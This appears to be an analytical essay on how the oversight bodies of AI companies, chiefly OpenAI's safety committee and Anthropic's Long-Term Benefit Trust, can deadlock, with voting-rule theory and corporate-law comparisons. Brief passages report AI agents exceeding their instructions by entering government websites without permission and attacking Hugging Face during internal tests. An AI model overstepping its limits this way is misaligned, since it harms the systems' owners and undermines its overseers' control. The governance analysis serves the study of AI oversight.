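The committee also needs to hear about a problem in time. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings as an observer, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety. So if management does not tell the company's board about a strange result, the agreements don't ensure that Kolter learns of it either. Toner described a similar position in 2023. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

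More staff might help the committee. Its members serve part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has employees of its own. When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer suggests that the committee depends on the company for most of its technical work, but it is weak evidence about the committee's authority because the question was about staff.

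### Who decided the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI slowed down several times after the attack. In August it paused some training and testing of a model called Astra and announced new safeguards, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In late September it paused the training of its most advanced models because agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites without permission. Days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

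The published accounts do not establish whether the committee or management made these decisions. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the September pause and the delay to OpenAI. CBS News reports that OpenAI had "chosen not to release" the model. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, also says "the company" decided. None of the three mentions the committee. Not For Private Gain, which was looking for signs that the committee was active, also attributes the August pause to the company.

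Management seems more likely than the committee to have made the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision in public, whereas Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's incidents by the time Christiano joined. If Jain's team withdrew the model before the committee's final review, the committee never had to vote. But the committee could have caused the delay without a vote by asking for data that the company could not supply, as Kolter said it had done with earlier models.

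Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its authority. Kolter described two formal requests when he testified in May, but that was before any of the pauses began, so the requests don't help explain these decisions.

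## Where could Anthropic's trust and board reach deadlock?

Nine of the eleven directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the company's board. At Anthropic, by contrast, none of the trustees who choose most of the directors was a director in October 2026. This separation makes the trustees more independent of management, but a serious dispute may have to pass through several groups, each of which can split.

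One of those groups is new. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17* reports an offer of 980 million shares at $83 each. The offer totaled a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Under the final prospectus, a special share gives the company's seven founders a majority of the votes on most stockholder matters.

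### Three linked votes

| Who votes | What they decide | Votes necessary if every seat is filled |
|---|---|---|
| Five trustees | Who joins the trust, and who fills most of the board's seats | Three, if they decide by simple majority |
| Seven founders, through Founder LLC | How to cast 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, which elects the other directors | Four |
| Seven directors | What the company does and who runs it | Four, if they decide by simple majority |

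The trustees hold one Class T share, which has no claim on the company's profits. They can use it to elect and remove their own directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. They would have to choose directors who were willing to dismiss him.

Founder LLC, a separate company, holds one Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, and new share issues don't reduce that percentage. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to cast the share's votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Public investors buy Class A shares, which have one vote each and together carry the other 49.9%. If four founders agree, they win a general stockholder vote even when the other three founders and every investor oppose them. The main exception is the election of the trustees' directors,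 in which the Class F share has no vote.

Under Delaware law, a merger or a change to the charter, the company's founding document, normally needs the approval of both the board and the stockholders. If the trustees' directors controlled the board, they could refuse to propose a change, and four founders could reject any change the board did propose. Both groups would be what Tsebelis calls veto players. A disagreement about the company's structure could therefore last for years, though ordinary business could continue.

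### Does the trust elect three directors or four?

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report, says the trustees choose four of the seven directors. Holders of the Class F and Class A shares elect the other three. Two of these are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, and Anthropic had not yet named the third when Reuters saw the filing in September. The Associated Press describes three directors on each side and a seventh whom the trustees nominate, subject to the consent of the board's nominating committee.

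Both accounts can be right if the seventh director formally holds one of the trustees' seats. Reuters would then be correct to count four, but the trustees could choose only three of the four freely. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* supports this reading. It describes the trustees' directors as a majority of the board but calls one of their seats "trickier". The charter should show whether the committee must consent again when the seventh director's term ends, and whether the trustees alone can remove that director.

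The nominating committee can refuse one of the trustees' candidates, so it may decide whether the trustees get a working majority. Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Nasdaq stock exchange normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trustees' power, and it has used the exemption to put Amodei on the committee.

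How much this matters depends on who else is on the committee. If it has three members and decides by majority, two directors elected by the trustees could outvote her, but with one ally she could keep the seat empty.

The consent rule is sensible in that a seventh director whom both sides accept could settle disputes between the other six, and neither side could dismiss her as the other's agent. But until she is in office, anyone who benefits from a board of six has a reason to block candidates, and a committee can do that without openly rejecting anyone by asking for another round of interviews.

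### A board split three to three

Anthropic's board had six members for at least part of 2026. When Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, joined, Anthropic announced that the trustees' appointees had become a majority. Jay Kreps, another of their appointees, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October.

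That left three directors whom the trustees had appointed: Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former White House official Chris Liddell. The other three were the Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

This board could not deadlock on most questions, because under the charter in force that October the chief executive broke ties, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. But the rule made the empty seat a serious loss for the trustees. Their appointees could win 4–3 with Kreps, but without him the same disagreement ended 3–3 and Dario Amodei decided it. The tie-break may have changed or disappeared, because loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the share sale.

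Suppose the seventh seat is empty, the two groups of directors disagree, and management can release a model without the board's approval.

| Proposal | Who supports it | If the chief executive breaks ties | If there is no tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a release that management wants | The trustees' three | Fails, and the model comes out | Fails, and the model comes out |
| Loosen the company's safety policy | The other three | Passes | Fails, and the old policy stays |
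| Tighten the safety policy | The trustees' three | Fails | Fails |

If Amodei opposes them, the trustees' directors lose votes on their own proposals with or without the tie-break. The tie-break matters when the other side proposes a change. Without it, three directors could still block a proposal to weaken an existing safety policy.

A casting vote could also work in favour of caution. Amodei himself paused Anthropic's releases in November, and the trustees' appointees have mostly come from business. If they had wanted to end the pause early, he could have used a casting vote to keep it. Whether a casting vote makes the company safer therefore depends on who holds it.

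Amodei could not break a tie over his own dismissal, because he would have a conflict of interest. Under Delaware's default rule, a proposal needs a majority of the directors present. If he attended and abstained, six directors would be present and the trustees' three directors would fall one vote short, but if he stayed away, only five would be present and three votes would be enough.

An earlier version of the charter made some decisions even harder. According to loops, the company needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred investors for matters listed in a private agreement. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, so the trustees' four directors could not have decided these matters alone. The September charter no longer contained this rule, though a private agreement with investors may still give their director some special rights.

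Anthropic has also given its board a safety and risk committee. When the company filed its prospectus in October, the committee's only members were Narasimhan and Liddell, so either could block the other. The Standard does not mention any power for the committee to stop a release. If it has such a power, the effect of a 1–1 vote depends, as at OpenAI, on whether a release needs the committee's approval. A third member would prevent these ties, and whoever fills the empty board seat could take that role.

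### If the trustees split two to two

The trustees may also be evenly divided. In October 2026 Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, filled one of two empty places on the trust, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. The other trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security research centre; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. This left four trustees in office and one place empty.

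The trust agreement contains the rules for the trustees' votes. It was not public in early October, though loops thought Anthropic might release it as part of the share sale. The main public descriptions are Anthropic's 2023 announcement and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article by the trust's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman. They leave out most of the information needed to predict a deadlock.

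| Rule | What Anthropic and its lawyers have described |
|---|---|
| Size | Five voting trustees |
| Term | One year |
| Who chooses new trustees | The trustees in office, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive |
| Quota and quorum | Not described |
| Tie-break | Not described |
| Removal before a term ends | Not described |
| What happens if a term ends with no successor | Not described |

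Exhibits to the prospectus are the obvious place to look for the missing rules, because a company that sells shares to the public usually has to file its important agreements.

If the trustees decide by simple majority, three of the four in office must agree, so any two can block a decision. If they split 2–2 over Kreps's replacement, his seat stays empty. If they then split 2–2 over the fifth trustee, they also lack the person who could have broken the tie. OpenAI's six directors may have been stuck in the same way in 2023, if Gwern's account is right.

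The company would keep operating if the trustees were split. The three directors they had elected would stay on the board until successors replaced them. The split would also make those directors more secure, since two trustees who supported a director could prevent the other two from removing him.

One-year terms might end the deadlock, but not necessarily fairly. Suppose the terms end on different dates and a trustee cannot vote on her own renewal. The first trustee up for renewal has one ally and two opponents, so she loses 2–1. If she has to leave at once, her opponents outnumber her ally and can fill both empty seats. The side whose members happened to come up for renewal later would then control the trust.

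The result changes if every decision needs three votes, no matter how many trustees are in office. Her two opponents could then neither reappoint nor replace her. If she stayed until the trustees chose a successor, the trust would remain split. If she had to leave, the other three would all have to agree on every decision, and one more departure would leave the trust unable to act. A court can usually appoint a trustee when a seat can't be filled any other way, but the appointment could come too late for a decision about a model.

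Frequent renewals also put pressure on trustees before any deadlock. Morley and colleagues present the one-year term as a way for trustees to evaluate one another often. On a small trust, a member who alone opposes a popular director may need the colleagues she annoyed to vote for her renewal within months.

The trust also has an administrative trustee, based in Delaware to keep the trust under that state's courts and law. Morley and colleagues describe this trustee's powers as narrow. They probably don't include breaking ties.

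### If one founder leaves

Founder LLC has seven members, all founders, so they cannot tie if everyone votes. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to The Straits Times. The table assumes that nobody replaces a founder who leaves, although the filing mentions successors.

| Founders who remain | Votes necessary | Possible tie |
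|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | None |
| 6 | 4 | 3–3 |
| 5 | 3 | None |
| 4 | 3 | 2–2 |
| 3 | 2 | None |
| 2 | The special share begins to expire | – |

If the founders split 4–3 and one of the four leaves, they are tied 3–3. The definition of "cause", and who judges it, could therefore decide a close dispute. The Straits Times doesn't mention a tie-break. If there is none, the result depends on what Founder LLC does with a share when its members can't agree how to vote it. The next table uses Delaware's default rules, which Anthropic can partly change in its charter or bylaws.

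| What Founder LLC does | Election of the three other directors | Merger or charter change |
|---|---|---|
| Casts its vote | The founders' choice wins | The founders' choice wins |
| Attends but abstains | Class A holders choose | Fails |
| Stays away | No quorum, so the sitting directors remain | No quorum, so nothing changes |

If Founder LLC stays away from a stockholder meeting, the other stockholders have only 49.9% of the votes, short of the majority needed for a quorum under the default rule. If it attends but abstains, the meeting is valid and the candidates with the most Class A votes win. A merger would still fail, because it needs a majority of all votes, including those not cast.

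Three of the six founders could benefit from an abstention by Founder LLC. Suppose they and most outside investors prefer one board candidate, while the other three founders prefer another. If the first three refuse to compromise and the LLC abstains, the investors' votes elect the candidate those three wanted. The founders' personal holdings would hardly affect the result, since each has between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares and the two groups' votes would roughly cancel out.

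Deadlock seems unlikely soon. The Straits Times notes that the seven co-founders have stayed together for more than five years, and colleagues who know each other that well can usually settle a disagreement before a formal vote. But co-founders can also fall out, and these seven now control most stockholder votes at a company with an expected value of $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard.

Once the Class F share has expired, the board will change more slowly. The Standard reports that Anthropic will then divide its directors into three groups of similar size, which serve three-year terms. With seven directors, the groups would have two, two and three members. A hostile buyer would have to win two annual elections to get a majority if stockholders elected all seven directors, and could never get more than three seats if the trustees still elected four.

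The plan is mainly a defence against takeovers, but it would also keep a divided board in place longer. At most three seats would come up for election in any year, and by default stockholders can remove members of a board with staggered terms only for cause. The charter would need to exempt the directors chosen by the trustees from that rule, or the trustees could no longer replace a director immediately.

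### Who can overrule the trustees?

Stockholders have always been able to change the trust without its consent, though the procedure and who can use it seem to have changed.

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make an important change to the trust. The trustees could agree on it with the stockholders. Until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, they could instead agree on it with the company's directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also make the change alone. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and said the necessary supermajority would rise as the trustees' power grew.

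The second route has presumably closed, since the trustees now elect a majority of the board. The first requires the trustees' consent, which they cannot give if they split 2–2. The stockholders' supermajority would then be the only way to amend the trust, even if all four trustees agreed that they needed a tie-break rule and disagreed only about which one. They could have avoided this by adopting a rule while they still agreed on one.

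| Arrangement | What stockholders can do without the trustees | Necessary majority |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 design | Change the trust and its powers | A rising supermajority, with no percentage in either description |
| The charter of September 2026 | Nothing under the charter itself | The trust agreement probably contains an override |
| The structure after the share sale | Founders and employees together can overrule the trustees, on thezvi's reading | The new charter and trust agreement should show it |

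The first two rows are somewhat inconsistent. Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter and the trust agreement used the same amendment rules. In the September charter, loops found only a way to convert the trustees' share into an ordinary one, which requires the trustees' consent and supermajorities of several other classes. The charter may have changed since 2023, or it may rely on rules in the trust agreement.

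After the share sale, employees other than the founders have a vote through Class E shares. These shares carry votes only on special matters, have no economic value and expire when the founders' share does. According to thezvi, employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Anthropic's employees could vote to overrule the trustees, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave when they helped bring down a board in 2023.

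The new structure gives large investors much less influence over an override than people once feared. Google and Amazon receive Class N shares, which normally have no vote. If an override needed 75% of a general stockholder vote, investors could not pass one without the founders, because everyone other than the founders has at most 49.9% of the votes. With the remaining 50.1%, the founders would need another 24.9 percentage points, or about half of the other votes. If the threshold were 85%, they would need about 70% of the other votes. The real rule may count the classes separately, in which case these figures don't apply, but according to thezvi, an override would still need the founders' support.

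### Is the trust powerless?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, raised the best-known doubts in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The company had therefore not shown that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked. Even if stockholders never used this power, trustees who expected to lose a stockholder vote might not oppose them in the first place.

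Anthropic included the override because it saw the trust as an experiment. The company wanted the trustees to be hard to bypass when the stakes were high, but thought few people would design such a body correctly at the first attempt. A permanently tied trust is the kind of mistake that somebody outside it should be able to fix. Morley and colleagues add that the override protects stockholders against the trustees' actions, which is closer to Stein-Perlman's concern.

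Both arguments depend on what share of the votes it takes to overrule the trustees. If it takes 90%, the override is a remedy for disasters. If it takes 60%, the founders may need only a little help to reach it, and the trustees have power mainly while the founders approve of how they use that power. Publishing the threshold would settle more of this dispute than describing the trust's purpose again.

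Stein-Perlman also worried that Anthropic had not published the milestones at which the trustees would gain more seats. He dropped this objection, though not his concern about the override, after learning that the trustees would elect two of five directors from July 2024 and three from that November. He later obtained the old charter from the state of Delaware, and in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* he quotes one milestone, $6 billion in total funds raised. Anthropic had comfortably passed this by November 2024.

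The appointments since then show that the trustees can use their main power, which is to fill board seats, though they were slow to do so. Their appointees became a majority only when Narasimhan joined, well after November 2024, and lost that majority when Kreps resigned. A careful search takes time, and the trustees may have thought a good director was worth the wait, but they give up some of that power whenever they leave a seat empty.

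The trustees' choice of directors is weaker evidence of their independence. Narasimhan has spent years getting drugs through strict safety regulation, which is useful experience for a board that oversees AI, but none of the three appointees still on the board in October was an AI safety researcher. The trust's own membership has also shifted away from AI safety. Its first members included Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the four in office in October were specialists in global health, national security, economics and physics. thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

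That need not be a weakness. The trustees choose directors and do not assess models, and an experienced outsider may be better at noticing when a chief executive is avoiding a question. They also have a broad right to request information from the company, which can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer data or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. If the trustees know what to ask for, they are in a better position than OpenAI's directors were in 2023, who thought management was withholding information from them.

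It is unclear whether the trustees would choose a director whom management did not want. The company picked the first trustees, and they must consult its directors and chief executive before choosing new trustees. Daniela Amodei publicly welcomed both Narasimhan and Bernanke. Her approval doesn't show that the trustees deferred to her, since both sides can want the same person, and a company would hardly criticise a new appointee in its own announcement. But because she approved, these appointments didn't test the trustees' power, and neither did Kreps's departure, because he resigned. If the trustees insisted on a seventh director whom the Amodeis opposed, the outcome would be much better evidence of that power.

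## Which rules keep an oversight body able to act?

Suppose a board of seven has one empty seat, every motion needs four votes, and the six members split 3–3 on whether to release a model. If the company needs the board's approval, the motion to release fails and the model stays inside the company. If the company can go ahead unless the board stops it, the motion to stop fails and the company releases the model. The members hold the same views in both cases, so the result depends on whoever wrote the default into the rules, perhaps years earlier.

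### Who gains when the board does nothing?

| Split among the six | Release needs the board's approval | Release goes ahead unless the board stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 4–2 for release | Released | Released |
| 3–3 | Held back | Released |
| 4–2 against release | Held back | Held back |

With a quota of four, the default outcome matters only at 3–3. If motions needed five votes, the default would decide all three rows, so a body that raises its quota should also review its default. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, warn that too high a majority or quorum could bias a board towards inaction. Inaction can be cautious or reckless, depending on what the company is allowed to do in the meantime.

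If a release needs the board's approval, its opponents gain from delay. They can ask for one more test, stay away so that the board lacks a quorum, or turn down every candidate for the seventh seat. Supporters can use the same tactics if a release goes ahead unless the board blocks it, and management can help them by telling the board about the model just before the release.

Management usually has more ways to cause delay than the overseers do, because it controls the test results and often the calendar and appointments. This is a strong argument for requiring the overseers' approval before release. If a company can release its model whenever the overseers fail to decide, it does best by being slow to hand over evidence and fill empty seats. Requiring approval gives a company that wants to sell its model a reason to do both quickly.

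A rule that requires approval lets three of the six members hold back a useful model indefinitely. If the rule covers every change to a model, they can also hold back a repair to one already in use. A better rule would set a separate default for each kind of decision, based on which outcome would do the least harm if it turned out to be wrong. Unless a majority agreed otherwise, the company would keep a model's weights private but could fix a security flaw at once. A long training run would stop at agreed checkpoints until the board approved the next stage, because otherwise the run would continue whenever the board failed to decide.

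The rules also have to define what counts as a release. If the word covers only sales to the public, a company could give the model to its own staff or to fifty large customers without asking the board. A hold that expires after 30 days protects very little, because supporters of the release can wait it out, as a bare majority of cardinals could have done under the 1996 conclave rules.

### Odd numbers and casting votes

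An odd number of seats is easy to adopt and prevents ties as long as everyone votes. But if each of seven members independently misses one meeting in twenty, an even number will attend about 26% of meetings, which makes ties possible. Conflicts of interest and abstentions can also leave an even number of votes. A board can name a substitute who votes only when a regular member is missing, though whoever chooses the substitute then gains some influence over close votes.

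A casting vote, which lets the chair break ties, works even when seats are empty. It suits decisions that the company can't leave open. But it can give the chair a lot of power. If six members each voted by coin toss, 31% of decisions would be tied 3–3, and the chair would settle all of them.

A casting vote also gives the chair a reason to keep an opponent's seat empty, because a 4–3 defeat then becomes a 3–3 tie, which the chair can break. Anthropic's chief executive gained this advantage when Jay Kreps resigned. An independent chair would have less to gain from a vacancy than a chair who runs the company. A casting vote is unnecessary for release decisions if models are already held back by default.

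### Keeping the seats full

Many boards let members whose terms have ended stay until a successor arrives. This prevents a vacancy when the appointers are slow, but only if the member is willing to stay. Allen Dickerson could have remained at the Federal Election Commission in 2025, but he chose to leave, and the commission lost its quorum. The rule does not help when a member resigns or dies.

A member who stays on in this way is also less independent. Her appointers can keep her for years by not naming a successor, or remove her at any time by naming one. If she wants to stay, she has a reason to please them at every vote. Limiting such extensions to, say, one year would reduce this problem, but the board would then need another way to fill the seat.

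The rules could let an outsider, such as a court or a university president, fill any seat still empty after a deadline. In the earlier example, a permanent member accepted one candidate in ten and took three months to examine each, so the seat stayed empty for 30 months on average. A one-year deadline would cut the average to about ten months, but the outsider would make 66% of the appointments if the member remained just as selective.

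She would probably reject fewer candidates, since the outsider would fill the seat at the deadline if she rejected everyone. She would compare each candidate with the person she expected the outsider to choose. If she expected to like the outsider's choice better, she would still block everyone until the deadline. People who want to influence the board would therefore have the same reason to influence the outsider, so an outsider who depends on the company for donations or consulting work would be a poor choice.

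### What staggered terms do for companies

Staggered terms stop anyone from replacing most of a board in one election, and research on corporate takeovers suggests they are a strong defence. In *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002) studied hostile bids (attempts to take over a company against its board's wishes) made between 1996 and 2000. No bidder won a shareholder vote against an "effective" staggered board, meaning one that a bidder could not get round by dismissing directors early or adding seats. They found that such a board raised a target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61% but reduced its shareholders' returns by roughly 8–10%.

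Economists disagree about whether staggered boards make companies more valuable. Some of the best evidence comes from changes that the companies did not choose.

| Study | What it compared | Effect of staggered boards on value |
|---|---|---|
| A Massachusetts law of 1990 | Companies before and after the state imposed staggered boards | Positive, mainly at innovative companies |
| Two Delaware court rulings | Companies when one court weakened staggered boards and a higher court restored them weeks later | Negative |
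| Companies from 1991 to 2013 | Up to 2,961 companies, with and without staggered boards | None that is statistically significant |

Daines's Massachusetts study, *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value*, also found that companies spent more on research and produced more and better patents. It attributes this to directors feeling safe enough to support projects that take years to produce returns. The Delaware study, *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders*, more cautiously describes its results as consistent with the idea that weakening staggered boards raised value.

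The third row comes from *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), a summary by three finance and law professors. They reproduced both the negative and the positive results of earlier research. The negative effect disappeared when they accounted for other rules that protect managers, and the positive one disappeared when they split the 23 years of data into two periods. They concluded that staggered boards probably help some companies and harm others. *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017), whose positive findings are part of this dispute, also found the benefit at particular kinds of company, including innovative ones.

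A company's age may explain some of the disagreement. *Thirty Years of Change* (Guernsey, Guo and colleagues, 2024) covers nearly all listed US companies from 1991 to 2020. In the first two decades, staggered boards were associated with higher value at newly listed companies and lower value at older ones. The pattern disappeared in the 2010s, when older companies became more likely to drop their staggered boards. By then 73% of the youngest companies had a staggered board, compared with 33% of the oldest. Guernsey and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect, but their results suggest that protection should come with a review date.

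Newly listed companies seem to value the protection of a staggered board. Governance Intelligence's *Almost nine in 10 companies chose classified boards at IPO, research shows* (2025) reports on a law firm's survey of 225 companies, in which 88% had staggered boards immediately after listing. Under Anthropic's plan, by contrast, directors will get staggered terms only after the founders' special share expires. Anthropic will be an older company by then, and the evidence on staggered boards is less favourable for older companies.

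These studies measure shareholders' gains and losses, which are a poor guide to whether directors notice a dangerous model. The finding about delay is more useful for an oversight body. Staggered terms would stop a company from replacing every overseer after one unwelcome decision, but they would also keep a careless majority or a divided board in place for longer. Staggered terms would not stop members from leaving under pressure, as three of OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

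### Who decides what counts as cause?

Staggered terms offer little protection if someone can dismiss members before their terms end. Schuett and colleagues recommend that removal require both a special majority and a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct. Members should never lose their seats over the substance of their decisions. The paper doesn't test this advice, but the advice follows from the aim of letting members vote as they think right.

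Dismissing a board member should require both a supermajority and a listed cause. If a supermajority were enough, a large faction could dismiss a member because of her votes. A small faction could do the same if only a listed cause were required and it could decide that she had broken the code, for example by speaking too frankly to an outside evaluator. Having someone independent decide the facts would help, though a hearing takes time.

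A supermajority rule can also protect members who should be removed. If removing a member of a seven-person board takes five of the other six votes, a member with two loyal friends on the board is safe, even after serious misconduct. For some failures, the rules could remove a member automatically, without a vote. For example, a member who misses four meetings in a row could lose her seat, which would stop an absent member from acting as a permanent no vote.

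Members who serve a single long term, as those of the Federal Election Commission do, face no pressure to please colleagues in order to be reappointed. But the board loses each member when she knows the work best.

### Removing someone only by choosing a successor

Germany's constitution prevents empty seats in a different way. Under Article 67, parliament can dismiss the chancellor only by electing a successor with the votes of a majority of all its members, at least 48 hours after the motion. This is called a constructive vote of no confidence. A majority that opposes the chancellor but can't agree on a replacement could win an ordinary vote of no confidence, but not this one.

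The difference would matter on a divided oversight body. Suppose three of seven members think the chair is too cautious and two think she is too lenient. Five members want her removed, but the two groups would choose opposite replacements, so she stays. The board avoids a vacancy but keeps a chair whom most members distrust.

The Bundestag's *Konstruktives Misstrauensvotum* (2014) lists only two attempts to use the constructive vote of no confidence between 1949 and March 2014. In April 1972, the opposition tried to remove Willy Brandt. Several members of his coalition had gone over to the opposition because of his policy of reconciliation with the communist East, and the opposition thought it had enough support. It got 247 votes and needed 249, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Willy Brandt nach dem Misstrauensvotum im Bundestag (27. April 1972)*. The second attempt,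 in October 1982, replaced Helmut Schmidt with Helmut Kohl.

Brandt kept his job but lacked a working majority. In a recording on the website Willy Brandt Biography (2016), he said that only the voters could help "to overcome the draw in the parliament." According to the German broadcaster DW, he deliberately lost a vote of confidence in September to bring about an election. His party won 45.8% of the vote that November, almost seven months after the attempt to remove him. The procedure had kept a chancellor in office but had not enabled parliament to decide. Ending the deadlock took a different rule and an outside body, the electorate, and an AI company's safety committee has no electorate to appeal to.

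The small number of attempts doesn't show how many chancellors the rule kept in office. Germany also had few and fairly disciplined parties for most of this period, so its governments might have lasted under an ordinary no-confidence rule. *Government Termination and Government Stability* (Rubabshi-Shitrit and Hasson) argues that the constructive vote was meant to strengthen governments at parliament's expense, and that a stable government isn't necessarily effective.

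Spain's version may be more useful for a body in which a minority can demand replacements. Under Article 113 of its constitution, a tenth of the deputies can propose a new prime minister, but replacing the old one takes an absolute majority. If the motion fails, the deputies who signed it cannot propose another in the same session. Under a rule like this, a minority of an oversight body could force a vote on a member, but could not remove her on its own or keep calling votes in the same session.

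The benefit of naming a successor also depends on who is chosen. In 2023, OpenAI's directors replaced their first interim chief executive after two days. They would have been in a stronger position with someone who had agreed to take the job permanently and whom the staff would accept.

### Will the voting rule itself last?

Members who keep losing votes may try to change the quota. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) calls a voting rule self-stable if members would not replace it using its own amendment procedure. For example, if changing the quota takes three votes, the present quota is self-stable when no alternative has three supporters.

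In the model, members choose a quota before they know what the next proposal will be. Each knows only how likely she is to favour it. Her payoff is 1 if the outcome is what she wants and 0 otherwise. Her ideal quota is therefore the smallest number of supporters for which she would probably be one of them.

One of the paper's examples has five members. Three each have a 50% chance of favouring any change, the fourth has a 37.5% chance, and the fifth, the most cautious, has an 18.75% chance. The table gives the resulting chance that each member is among the supporters.

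| Number who favour the change | Each of the first three | Fourth member | Fifth member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 16% | 6% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 34% | 15% |
| 3 | 72% | 57% | 28% |
| 4 | 89% | 81% | 52% |
| Ideal quota | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If the same quota applies to ordinary decisions and to changes in the quota itself, no quota lasts.

| Present quota | Who wants to change it | Result |
|---|---|---|
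| 1 | All five | They raise it |
| 2 | The fourth and fifth members | Their two votes are enough to raise it to 3 |
| 3 | The first three | Their three votes are enough to lower it to 2 |
| 4 | The first four | They lower it to 3 |
| 5 | All five | They lower it to 4 |

The board ends up switching between quotas of two and three, because a quota of two lets a minority change the rules. If the founding document forbids any quota below a majority, a quota of three is stable, because only the fifth member wants to raise it. Barbera and Jackson prove that excluding such low quotas always leaves at least one stable rule.

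Low quotas also let policy swing back and forth. If two of five members can change a policy, two who favour openness can loosen it, and two who favour caution can then tighten it again. Barbera and Jackson point out that this cannot happen with irreversible decisions. For an AI board, though, a low quota is worse in those cases, since any two members could publish a model's weights and the other three could never undo it.

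A body can also use one quota for ordinary decisions and a higher one for changing the rules. On a board of seven, majority rule is self-stable whatever the members' leanings if changing it takes six or seven votes. A two-thirds requirement may be too low to protect majority rule. In another of the paper's examples, 11 of 16 members almost always favour change and five almost never do. The 11 are just enough for two-thirds, and they would vote to lower the quota for ordinary decisions from nine to six. They expect that when only six members favour a change, all six will come from their group, so each of the 11 has a better than even chance of favouring it.

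Changing a voting rule has to require at least as large a majority as the rule itself. Barbera and Jackson describe how California required two-thirds of voters to approve certain school bonds and taxes, but let a bare majority change that requirement. In 2000 a proposal to lower it to 55% passed with 53.4% of the vote. An AI company would make the same mistake if its safety committee needed five votes out of seven to approve a release, but the company's board could rewrite the committee's rules by simple majority.

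The paper shows that if all members are equally likely to favour change, they all prefer simple majority, even if each has only a 1% chance of favouring change. This is because each member is more likely to be on the larger side of any split. A board whose members are all equally cautious would therefore not need a high quota.

That conclusion depends on members caring as much about getting a release they favour as about stopping one they oppose, which is doubtful for a board that reviews dangerous models. Suppose instead that each of seven members cares three times as much about stopping a release. With five supporters, a member has a 5/7 chance of being one of them and a 2/7 chance of being an opponent with three times as much at stake, so she prefers to hold the model. With six supporters, she prefers to release it. All seven would therefore choose a quota of six, and none would want to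 change it later.

The model covers one future vote between two options by a fixed group of members. It does not apply to a body whose membership changes every year, and it does not assess whether the stable rule is good. A unanimous amendment rule would also keep a drafting mistake in place until every member agreed to fix it.

### What has happened since the 2023 design guide

In April 2023, before OpenAI's board broke up and Anthropic announced its trust, Schuett and colleagues set out options for bodies that promote ethical behaviour at AI companies. The options range from internal advisers to outside boards with binding powers. Their main points are that details such as the quorum can matter a great deal and that no single design suits every company.

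| Choice | Options in the paper | Later experience |
|---|---|---|
| Who fills seats | The company's board, a special committee or the sitting members | OpenAI's sitting directors could not agree on new colleagues in 2023 |
| How members leave | Their terms end, they resign or others remove them | One resignation cost the trustees' appointees their majority on Anthropic's board |
| How to count a majority | From all members or from those present | The Federal Trade Commission kept working after dismissals because its quorum depends on members in office; the Federal Election Commission, with a fixed quota, stopped |
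| When to meet | On fixed dates, when something happens, or both | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, when no release was due |
| Whether decisions bind | By contract for an outside board; hardly possible for an inside one | OpenAI promised two attorneys general that its committee could halt releases |

In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board was the only oversight body of this kind with binding powers, and Schuett and colleagues thought an internal one could hardly have them. OpenAI's committee is internal, but a promise to public officials gives it some of the force that a contract gives an outside board. Schuett and colleagues also suggested, as a question for further research, letting an ethics board appoint some of the company's directors, which Anthropic's trustees can now do.

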